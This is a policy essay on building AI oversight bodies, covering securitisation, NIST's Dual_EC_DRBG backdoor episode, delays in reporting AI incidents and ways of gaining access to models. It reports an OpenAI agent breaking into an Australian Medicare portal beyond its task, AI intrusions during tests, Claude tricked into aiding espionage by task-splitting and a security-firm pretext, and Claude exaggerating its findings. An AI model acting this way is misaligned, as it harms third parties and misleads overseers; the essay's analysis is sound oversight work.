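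Eventually outsiders can no longer tell a technical finding from a political one. Suppose the body declares a model dangerous while the model's developer is in a public quarrel with the defence ministry, and the testers answer to that ministry. The finding may be correct, but nobody outside can check it. This harms the body's standing with everyone, perhaps most with allied governments, which cannot press for an explanation through the courts, elections or committee hearings available to the country's own citizens.

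### The dispute over treating AI as a security matter

Scholars of international relations call it securitisation when leaders present a subject as a threat to survival and so move it out of ordinary politics. Several recent papers argue that this is happening to AI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the security framing turns policy questions that could have several legitimate answers into a yes-or-no question about national survival. The paper cites Vice President Vance's 2025 speech in Paris, in which he warned of hostile foreign adversaries weaponising AI. It also cites companies' comments to the government on its AI action plan, including Amazon's statement that policies promoting open markets best served the country's economic and national security interests.

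*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to how people use the word "safety". In safety engineering, a society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. The paper argues that AI governance has skipped the first step, so organisations with an interest in building and deploying AI set the limits themselves. The objection also applies to civilian testing bodies, but it is strongest where the limit is secret, as with the American threshold for covered models.

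Some of these capabilities are security threats, such as a model's ability to break into a power company's network, and it is accurate to describe them that way. The critics are more persuasive when they argue that the national security framing can justify opposing policies. Companies have used it to argue against regulation, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to suspend Anthropic's models. Because the same argument supports both policies, it does little to help anyone choose between them and mostly makes it harder to disagree.

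### How a suspect algorithm became a NIST standard

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has already had a dispute of this kind with the NSA over cryptography. The dispute is unusually well documented because NIST later opened its files to outside reviewers.

Computers protect messages with secret keys, which they make from random numbers. True randomness is hard to produce in quantity, so a program called a random-number generator stretches a small random seed into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read the messages, however strong the cipher.

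The NSA contributed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG to X9, a standards committee for the American financial industry, and the committee added it to a draft in 2003. NIST adapted the committee's work into its own standard, which it published in 2006 and which offered four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG. In internal documents that Edward Snowden later leaked, the NSA claimed to have become the "sole editor" of the NIST standard, according to the Benton Institute's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*. NIST has described the work as a collaboration.

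The generator uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a collection of points that can be added together. Adding a point to itself *s* times is easy, but someone who sees only the starting point and the result cannot feasibly work out *s*. The standard supplied two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and does two things in each round:

- It calculates *sQ* and releases most of the digits of one coordinate as its random output.
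- It calculates *sP* and uses one coordinate as the next secret number.

If nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related, someone who sees the output learns nothing useful about the next secret number. But whoever picks the points can start with *Q*, choose a private number *d*, and set *P* = *dQ*. That person can then take an output, reconstruct *sQ*, and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

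The result contains the generator's next secret number, which determines every later output. The two points look ordinary, and people without *d* cannot tell whether anyone has it.

The generator withheld only about 16 bits of *sQ*, so reconstructing it meant trying roughly 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do easily. Withholding so few bits also left the output slightly biased, as researchers showed in 2006, and that bias alone should have disqualified the generator. Withholding more bits would have removed the bias and made the back door impractical to use. The NSA said that no fix was necessary, and NIST accepted this. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the committee's review, suggested that the NSA might have said this to protect the back door.

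NIST had known about the possible back door since 2005, when members of X9 discussed it. Two cryptographers had applied for a patent that described how to generate the points so as to avoid it. NIST responded by adding a method for users to generate their own points, but it recommended the NSA's points, and products had to include them to pass NIST's validation programme. The NSA said it had generated its points in a secure, classified way. NIST took its word, partly because the Defense Department was already using the algorithm. NIST also had no elliptic-curve specialist at the time, and its overstretched staff concentrated on the generators they understood better.

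In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson demonstrated the problem at Crypto, a leading cryptography conference, and the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised it in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no plans to withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers. But only the person who had made the back door would have had such evidence. A NIST employee later told the reviewers that the institute had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

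### The disclosures and the outside review

In September 2013, news organisations reported that Snowden's documents described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the algorithm from its draft guidance the following April, citing both its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (NIST, 2014), and published the final version without it in 2015. By then more than 50 validated cryptographic modules included the algorithm, and it was the default in some versions of a widely used library from the security company RSA. Reuters reported that the US government had paid RSA $10 million to include it in a development kit, according to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*.

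Nobody outside the NSA has shown that *d* exists, and the NSA declined to discuss it with Reuters. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built a back door, while Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm. Felten added that including the algorithm would have been a mistake even if NIST had somehow known that the NSA was innocent, because the appearance of a back door discouraged people from adopting the standard.

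NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to investigate, and the committee recruited seven outside experts, including RSA co-inventor Ron Rivest, internet pioneer Vint Cerf, and Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel. The committee unanimously adopted its report in July 2014, according to *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (FCW, 2014). The committee told NIST to document its decisions openly, hire more cryptographers, and use open competitions where appropriate. Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the committee did not ask it to stop. It said that NIST had to be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, and should ask for changes to the legal requirement if that requirement interfered.

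Felten also examined the agreement between the two agencies. The 1989 version set up a joint working group that reviewed NIST's work on protecting sensitive federal systems before the public saw it, to check that it was consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and NIST could not act in the meantime. Felten thought that if this gave the NSA a veto, it would have been improper and possibly unlawful. The 2010 version kept the prior review but dropped the provision that froze NIST's work during a dispute. A designer who wants an intelligence agency to review an AI body's reports before publication should look closely at that provision, because a right to be consulted becomes a veto if the body cannot act until the dispute ends.

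NIST (2015) promised to disclose all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it. It also created an appeals procedure for people who thought it had broken its own rules, and began rewriting its agreement with the NSA. These changes were a return to the openness NIST had shown when it chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, now used around the world, through an open competition that drew entries and criticism from many countries. Lipner called that competition an example of best practice.

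These remedies only partly apply to AI. The Dual_EC_DRBG specification was public, so outsiders found its flaws soon after it appeared and could describe them exactly. The American process for testing AI models is classified, so outside researchers have no specification to examine. An AI oversight body could still follow NIST in publishing who commented on a test, what the body decided and why, with the dangerous details removed.

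### What the episode cost, and how allies reacted

Nobody seems to have reliably measured how much the episode damaged NIST. Felten noted that cryptographers still believed NIST had not wanted a back door and were willing to be convinced that it had reformed. Lipner described the damage as part of a longer history, in which nearly forty years of suspicion about the NSA had hurt both NIST's credibility and American companies that sell products built on NIST standards.

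The clearest evidence comes from the next American proposal. In 2014 the American delegation to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) introduced two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices with little computing power. According to iTnews, experts from Germany, Japan and Israel feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. They also objected that the NSA had not published its design reasoning and that there was no clear need for the ciphers. The NSA said it firmly believed they were secure. In 2017 the Americans distributed a 22-page explanation and dropped the weakest versions, but by then they had lost much of the goodwill. ISO rejected both ciphers in April 2018 after three and a half years of deliberation, as Ashur and Luykx record in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of the Simon and Speck*.

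Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but even he said that after Dual_EC_DRBG, trust in American government participants was "now non-existent". Outsiders could not separate the NSA's technical findings from its political ones. The ciphers may have been good, but the NSA could no longer get them judged on their merits alone. Distrust was probably not the only cause of the rejection, since the technical objections had some merit, but the missing explanation made both the distrust and the objections worse.

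There is less evidence about how allied governments see the NSA's role in AI. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting an American body as an arbiter of international standards. Their forecast concerns a body funded by American industry, not one run by an intelligence agency. Britain may find a security-led process easier to accept than Germany or Japan would, because it works closely with American intelligence.

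The EU has a further difficulty because its law treats AI partly as a threat to fundamental rights. An American certificate stating that a model falls below a secret threshold for hacking would give a European regulator almost no information about discrimination, even if the regulator believed it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares how the United States, the EU and China treat AI as a security matter, and finds that they use similar words, such as "safety" and "risk", but build incompatible rules around them.

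Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats on an American oversight body for allied governments and public-interest organisations, and protecting funds for assessments of privacy and other rights. They argue that a certificate from a body that excludes the people it affects will not be accepted in foreign markets. The reserved seats would give these groups a direct role, and the protected funds would keep neglected risks from being dropped when the budget is tight. In 2014, Lipner suggested a similar measure, an international panel of cryptographers for NIST, but only as an option.

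Giving outsiders seats on the board does less for procedural legitimacy. A privacy advocate who has to leave the room for the classified part of a meeting makes the body look respectable without being able to check its work. Allied officials with clearances could stay, but companies may object to showing unreleased products to foreign governments that promote their own AI industries. The seats would help much more if members could see the reasons behind a decision, question the testers, and publish a dissent that left out the secret details.

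### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI but doubt that it will do this well. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A CBS News poll found that most Americans did not expect government policy to ensure that AI is used appropriately. Fathom (2025) reported that 56 percent trusted independent experts to govern AI and 50 percent trusted technology companies, but only 35 percent trusted the federal government to provide effective and appropriate governance.

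The public does not, however, object to testing for security risks. *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the advocacy group AIPI, found 59 percent in favour of government tests of whether AI could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and 23 percent against. Given a choice between required and voluntary review, 65 percent preferred required review. Sharing safety standards with other countries had 55 percent support, even after respondents read that it could give foreign governments influence over American companies. Polls by advocacy groups need some caution, but this one gave arguments for both sides on every proposal except the choice between required and voluntary review, where it only described the two options.

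The RAND survey reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked the question closest to the design problem. It asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a public-private partnership or a multinational one, although most respondents also thought American leadership in AI was important. People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, while those more worried about China dominating AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. The question's wording limits what the survey shows about oversight, because someone might trust a partnership to run an AI system and still want a government agency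 to inspect it.

These questions cover the federal government as a whole, so they can't show whether people would trust the NSA less than NIST. They suggest, however, that trust follows party loyalty. Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). An oversight body that people associate closely with the president will probably gain and lose supporters at each election. Independent experts have a better starting point, but the public can recognise their independence only if it sometimes sees them disagree with the government.

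### The case for a security mission

There are still good reasons to put security at the centre of an oversight body. Companies have to protect unreleased models from thieves, including foreign intelligence services, and may refuse to show their most sensitive work to anyone without secure buildings and cleared staff. If a government sets up an open, representative body instead, companies may tell it very little.

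Britain offers some support for this argument. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits UK AISI with winning enough trust from leading developers to test models before release, a level of access the paper says no other independent body has achieved. But UK AISI is a civilian institute with links to the security services, so its success supports having cleared staff and good security, not letting an intelligence agency make the decisions. The paper also warns that working so closely with companies risks capture by industry and weakens the appetite for tougher enforcement.

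The political argument for a security focus is that a body that protects the country from hackers and bioweapons has support in every party, while one associated with fairness or misinformation may not survive the next election. Biden's AI safety institute could easily have disappeared under Trump, but it has survived since 2025 as CAISI, with a narrower focus on security. No one can be sure that the new mission saved it, but the mission clearly made it easier for the administration to keep.

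The mission has brought CAISI neither much money nor stable leadership. According to the Associated Press, the government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, but it is a little awkward for the centre to depend on a company whose models it tests. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports, so it has lost its most visible proof of independence.

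CAISI was also left out of the June order despite its security mission. A civilian body that justifies itself mainly by national security invites comparison with agencies that have far more money, secrets and influence. CAISI had two advantages over the NSA: outsiders could read its work, and companies, scientists and foreign governments had less reason to suspect its motives. As CAISI comes to resemble a small intelligence agency, it becomes harder to explain why the government needs both it and the NSA.

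The White House and the Commerce Department have had more to do with CAISI's troubles than the NSA has, so those troubles are not a clear case of security capture. But they do count against the idea that a security mission reliably protects a civilian body. NIST's cryptographers gained support another way. After the outside review called for more independent expertise and Congress passed a larger budget, NIST put an additional $6 million into their work, more than half of what CAISI now regularly receives in a year.

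## How a government can miss a dangerous capability

An independent, widely trusted oversight body can still learn about a dangerous capability too late. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) worried about strategic surprise, in which a hostile state does something with AI that other governments did not know was possible. They concluded that governments need their own capacity to evaluate the worst risks, including those from enemies' models. With American and European models, someone at the company that developed the model usually has the relevant information before any attack, or could easily get it. That information can fail to reach the government at several points.

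### Where the information is lost

A capability first appears during training, and Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that even the developer may initially be unaware of it. Such a capability can also appear without a large new training run. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and described its hacking skills as "emergent", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai said it had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and changed only the post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a vast body of text. A government that watched only for new base models would have missed GLM-5.3, which by October led the cyber ranking of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

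A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it, outside the June order's 30-day window. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards public models usually have. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later explained that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. Nobody had submitted the agent for a government cyber test because it was doing office work.

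A capability can also fall outside the tests. The American framework covers only hacking. It also reportedly does not cover open-source models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Testers can underestimate even a capability they are looking for, often because they stop too early. They usually limit the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model may process, which limits how long it can work on a problem. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. With two million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50 percent chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, it had the same chance on tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours. An oversight body limited to two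 million tokens would have reported a task length less than a third as long as the one found with ten million.

A government can also miss a dangerous capability by chance. In July 2026, British and American testers measured whether Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent, a repeat of the experiment would have about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of producing no successes, which would lead testers to conclude that Kimi K3 could not finish the attack. An attacker could keep trying until it worked. The test could also overstate the danger, because the simulated network had no active defenders and real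 ones often do.

### Reporting delays in 2026

A company may know about a capability for weeks without telling anyone. In three sets of incidents in 2026, AI systems broke into computers belonging to others, and the public did not find out for months.

| Incident | When it happened | When a government was told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September (84 days) | By 24 September (98 days) |
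| Intrusions by Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | About 19 September (111 to 141 days) |
| Intrusions by Anthropic's models during tests | From April | Unclear | 30 July (91 to 120 days after the first) |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about the exact day in April or May. For Gemini and Anthropic, the public dates do not show how long governments were unaware. The companies may have told officials privately much earlier, or not at all.

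The Australian case is much better documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company took another 29 days to report it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, it sent the report to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked only once a day. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read the email the next afternoon.

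The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's counterpart to the NSA), and took the portal offline that evening. Information Age reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. A ministerial aide had texted the agency's security chief to ask whether anyone had contacted the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute learned of the breach 93 days after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for 84 of those days and the government for nine. The agency had classed the incident as low impact, which was reasonable if it considered only what data had leaked. The incident mattered more to the institute because a model had hacked a government server during ordinary research.

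The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the agency did. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported it on 24 September, after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York. The security chief had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. OpenAI had published six other incident reports on 16 September but left this one out. Tom's Hardware suggests this was because OpenAI's reporting rules put cases that affect outsiders on a slower track. Some of the delay was sensible, since announcing the flaw while the portal was still online would have invited others to use it. It is harder to excuse the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the flaw and the agency that could fix it did not.

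Faster reporting rules would not help when the developer has not noticed anything to report. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, publicly disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Building an equal model

An adversary can reveal a dangerous capability by building a model that has it. The best public evidence on how long building one takes comes from open-weight models, many of them Chinese, because anyone can measure how far they trail the closed models of the leading American companies.

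Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. On hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months UK AISI had measured for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks that test particular skills. On simulated attacks that require long planning, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

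In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months. The gap may have widened since July, but the figures don't establish this because the two organisations use different tests. UK AISI warned that its result covered progress up to February and could not predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

The gap also depends on which part of hacking the tests measure. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said that GLM-5.2 had beaten Anthropic's coding agent at detecting one common type of flaw. But he said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw). UK AISI and CAISI's results for Kimi K3 a few weeks later supported him. On 41 known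 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so for an average of 20.

By November, open models looked more threatening. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a report in WIRED, describes a test in which the evaluation firm Vals had AI models attack two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73 percent of the objectives, while an OpenAI model available only to approved users completed 81 percent. The OpenAI model's lead was larger in the harder scenario, where it completed 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model completed 21. But each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker using DeepSeek could afford many more attempts.

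A government learns nothing directly about these rivals from pre-release access to American models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after that model's release. Both assessments appeared after officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, so the pause evidently did not cover Chinese models then. A hostile state also does not have to release its best model. The lag of open-weight models shows roughly when everyone gets a capability, but a well-funded intelligence service could have it sooner.

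### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its capabilities without having to train it, and can strip out the safeguards. There is less public evidence for this route than for the other two, and the well-known cases involve less sensitive models. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing them with researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. Neither leak gave an adversary a dangerous capability, but both came from people with authorised access. Releasing a model to trusted partners first, as the June order envisages, therefore creates more places where it can leak.

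Spies are interested in AI companies. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working for Chinese firms. Those files would help someone build a rival system but did not include a finished model. A successful theft of model weights might never become public, so the small number of known cases is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

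Distillation is training a model on another model's answers, which falls between building a model and stealing one. The Decoder reports that the US president's science adviser accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. If he is right, Anthropic's progress also speeds up a rival it is trying to stay ahead of. But distillation requires access to the model's answers, so a company that keeps a model internal is better protected.

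### Misusing a released model

An adversary can also use the product. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was working for a security firm. According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in for only a few decisions. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the Lyptus study that tested token budgets, lists the operation as the first documented large-scale espionage campaign run mainly by AI.

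Outside researchers could not check the percentage, because Anthropic published few technical details. The company also admitted that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated what it had found, which made the attack less effective than the percentage suggests. Anthropic discovered the campaign in mid-September and published its report about two months later, after closing the accounts, warning the victims and contacting the authorities. It could detect the campaign and close the accounts because Claude runs on servers where the company can watch for suspicious use. If the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, no company could have noticed or stopped them.

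### Calculating the government's lead

It is useful to put a number on how far ahead a government is. Its lead is the date on which an adversary gets a capability minus the date on which the government learns of it:

lead = adversary's date − government's date

A positive number gives the government time to prepare, and a negative number means that the adversary had the capability first.

Suppose a company finishes a model on day 0, gives the government access on day 60, and releases the model on day 90. An equally capable open-weight model appears on day 210, 120 days after the release, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of four months. The government has a lead of 210 − 60 = 150 days. If a spy had copied the weights on day 10, the lead would be 10 − 60 = −50 days. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the government got access on day 5.

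| How the adversary gets the capability | Adversary's date | Lead with access on day 60 | Lead with access on day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds or downloads an equal model | Day 210 | 150 days | 205 days |
| Misuses the released model | Day 90 | 30 days | 85 days |
| Steals the weights | Day 10 | −50 days | 5 days |

A 30-day review just before release is reasonably helpful against imitators but much less helpful against criminals who wait for the product to be released. It comes too late to help against someone who steals the model weights early. Access on day 5 barely helps against that thief either, because five days is too short to do much, so better security for the weights would be more useful.

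The example favors the government because it assumes officials understand the capability on the day they get access. If testing takes 20 days, every lead in the table shrinks by 20 days. If the tests miss the capability and officials learn of it only when someone uses it in an attack, the lead is zero at best. The government could also lose its lead if its test results leak.

### A hidden programme, and how outsiders learned of it

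The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is the classic example of a government missing a large, dangerous capability. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, and about a year later set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines. Behind this cover, tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox.

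Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that was part of the wider weapons programme, killing more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The scale of Biopreparat became clear only in October 1989, about 16 years after its founding, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described an even larger programme.

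The comparison fits secret AI work by a hostile state fairly well. Testing agreements with American companies would not reveal such work, so governments would need intelligence agencies and well-placed informants.

The comparison fits commercial AI companies poorly. Biopreparat had strong reasons to hide its capabilities, while a company has to show customers what its model can do. Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities itself. Soviet scientists also knew what they were trying to make, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model can do, so even an honest insider might have nothing to report. And AI models change too quickly for a government to wait years for a defector. A more relevant lesson is that informants can help inspectors. When American and British officials visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, Pasechnik's account helped them know what to look for, although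 their hosts concealed a good deal.

His information did not stop the programme quickly. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately in 1990, but Boris Yeltsin ordered the end of offensive work only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. For more than two years before that order, Western governments had good information but limited means of acting on it.

### Whether earlier knowledge helps

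In the Medicare case, Services Australia took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the flaw. If OpenAI had written to the agency on 12 August, when OpenAI's security team already had the incident on record, the agency could probably have closed the hole about four weeks sooner.

Mythos is a harder case for the view that the main problem is visibility. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. This is the company's own account, and it does not show how early the discussions started or how much officials learned. But it suggests that at least some officials knew about the model before the public did, without an adversary having to reveal it to them.

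The government nevertheless had no procedure ready. Trump signed the June order 56 days after the announcement, and the framework for reviewing models was due on 1 August, 116 days after the announcement. In the example above, a government that needed 116 days to organise its response would have 34 days left of its 150-day lead over an equally capable open-weight model. It would still be organising when criminals began misusing the released model.

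The companies in Project Glasswing could act at once because they had both the model and the code that needed fixing. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a study of 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview in April. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get the model, they disclosed about 120 percent more software flaws, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. The gain was only about 40 percent compared with 26 large firms from outside China. Anthropic chose the firms and may have picked those already best at finding flaws, and the disclosed flaws were not necessarily repaired. Still, even a 40 percent gain suggests that a few months' head start is valuable to someone who can use it.

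Defenders can lose that head start between writing a fix and getting it installed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes in Firefox's public code but had not yet sent them to users, so anyone could read them and work out the flaws. Finding a flaw early therefore helps users only if the update reaches them before an attacker studies the fix. Warning a government early has the same limitation, because hospitals and water companies still have to install the fixes.

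These cases suggest that a government should build the capacity to respond before it receives an alarming test result. Early access is still useful, because a government that learns nothing cannot prepare. Winter and Bullock argue that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond in a measured way. They oppose heavy regulation now and would instead spend very large sums on this capacity, even if most of the money turned out to be wasted. Their argument assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years. But a much smaller investment looks justified even without that assumption, because equally capable open-weight models now follow closed ones within months, and the American government took almost four months just to design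 a voluntary review.

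## How an oversight body obtains access to models

Companies hold the frontier models and most of the information about them, so a government has to ask, pay or compel the companies to share either. The table lists the ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Means of access | What the company hands over | When | May it refuse? | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing agreement | Use of the model, often with fewer safeguards | Usually shortly before release | Yes | Nothing in law |
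| Outside evaluators working inside the company | Whatever the company lets them see | Continuously | Yes | Bad publicity |
| Contract tying funding to access | Use of each new model | For the length of the contract | Only by breaking the contract | A lawsuit |
| Duty to report | Information about the model | After an incident, or at intervals | No | Penalties |
| EU request for information | Documents and answers | Whenever the Commission asks | No | A further request, then fines |
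| EU evaluation | The model itself | When the answers are insufficient | No | Fines, possibly a ban on sale in the EU |
| Compulsory testing (proposed in the US) | The model itself | Before release | No | Depends on the bill |

The ranking is by legal force, not visibility. An evaluator invited to work inside a company may learn more than a regulator who can demand any document but doesn't know which ones exist.

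### Agreements that a company can leave

CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 extended coverage to three of those developers. Like CAISI, UK AISI can test models only with the companies' permission.

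Testers under such an agreement usually work through an interface that the company runs, so they cannot copy the model's weights, and they see only the versions the company offers. The company also decides when they get access, and the testers have no legal remedy if it refuses access. Companies have cooperated anyway, partly because government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that the companies do not.

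In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay committing Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the essay also urged a slower pace of AI development and that Altman agreed.

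Embedded evaluators could examine models that a company uses only internally, which are the largest gap in the testing agreements. An evaluator working inside OpenAI with permission to read its agents' logs might have noticed the Medicare breach weeks before the company's own review did. The difficulty is getting that permission. American bank supervisors also keep examiners inside the largest banks, but the law entitles those examiners to see the bank's records, and they answer to a public agency. A company's pledge to host evaluators guarantees neither, so its value depends on who picks the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they may report their findings to a government without asking the company first.

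If AI companies paid for their own oversight body, a company that disliked a finding could punish the body by withholding its money and its next model. To make access harder to withdraw, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose multi-year commitments that tie funding to access. If a company signs for five years and the body publishes a damaging report in the second, the company must still pay and hand over its next model, or it breaks its contract. But the contract does not bind companies that never signed, and the body will be tempted to go easy on the company in the fifth year, when it needs the company to renew.

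### Duties to report

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The practices introduce the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order requires agencies to use in place of "AI", according to ExecutiveGov.) The actions of OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal fit this definition. The National Law Review explains that the definition excludes anything an adversary directed the model to do, so the Chinese group's use of Claude in 2025 does not qualify.

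Under the practices, companies should preserve the evidence an investigator would need, such as the model's weights, time-stamped logs and any actions that a safeguard blocked. After an incident, they should notify the owners of the affected systems, meet their legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily send details to CAISI and the NSA, including details of near misses. The NSA therefore receives information under this arrangement but does not decide what anyone tests or publishes. CAISI led the drafting, which shows that it still issues public guidance even though it has stopped publishing its evaluations of American models.

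A company can ignore the practices without breaking the law, but the National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. That would give them some force in lawsuits and contracts after an accident.

Some American states already require reporting. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, treats California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as an emerging consensus. OpenAI draws from them a list of minimum duties, including testing for severe risks, publishing safety plans, reporting critical incidents, and hiring an independent auditor every year to check compliance. But California's law, as enacted in 2025, does not require an annual outside audit. It gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert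 the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report.

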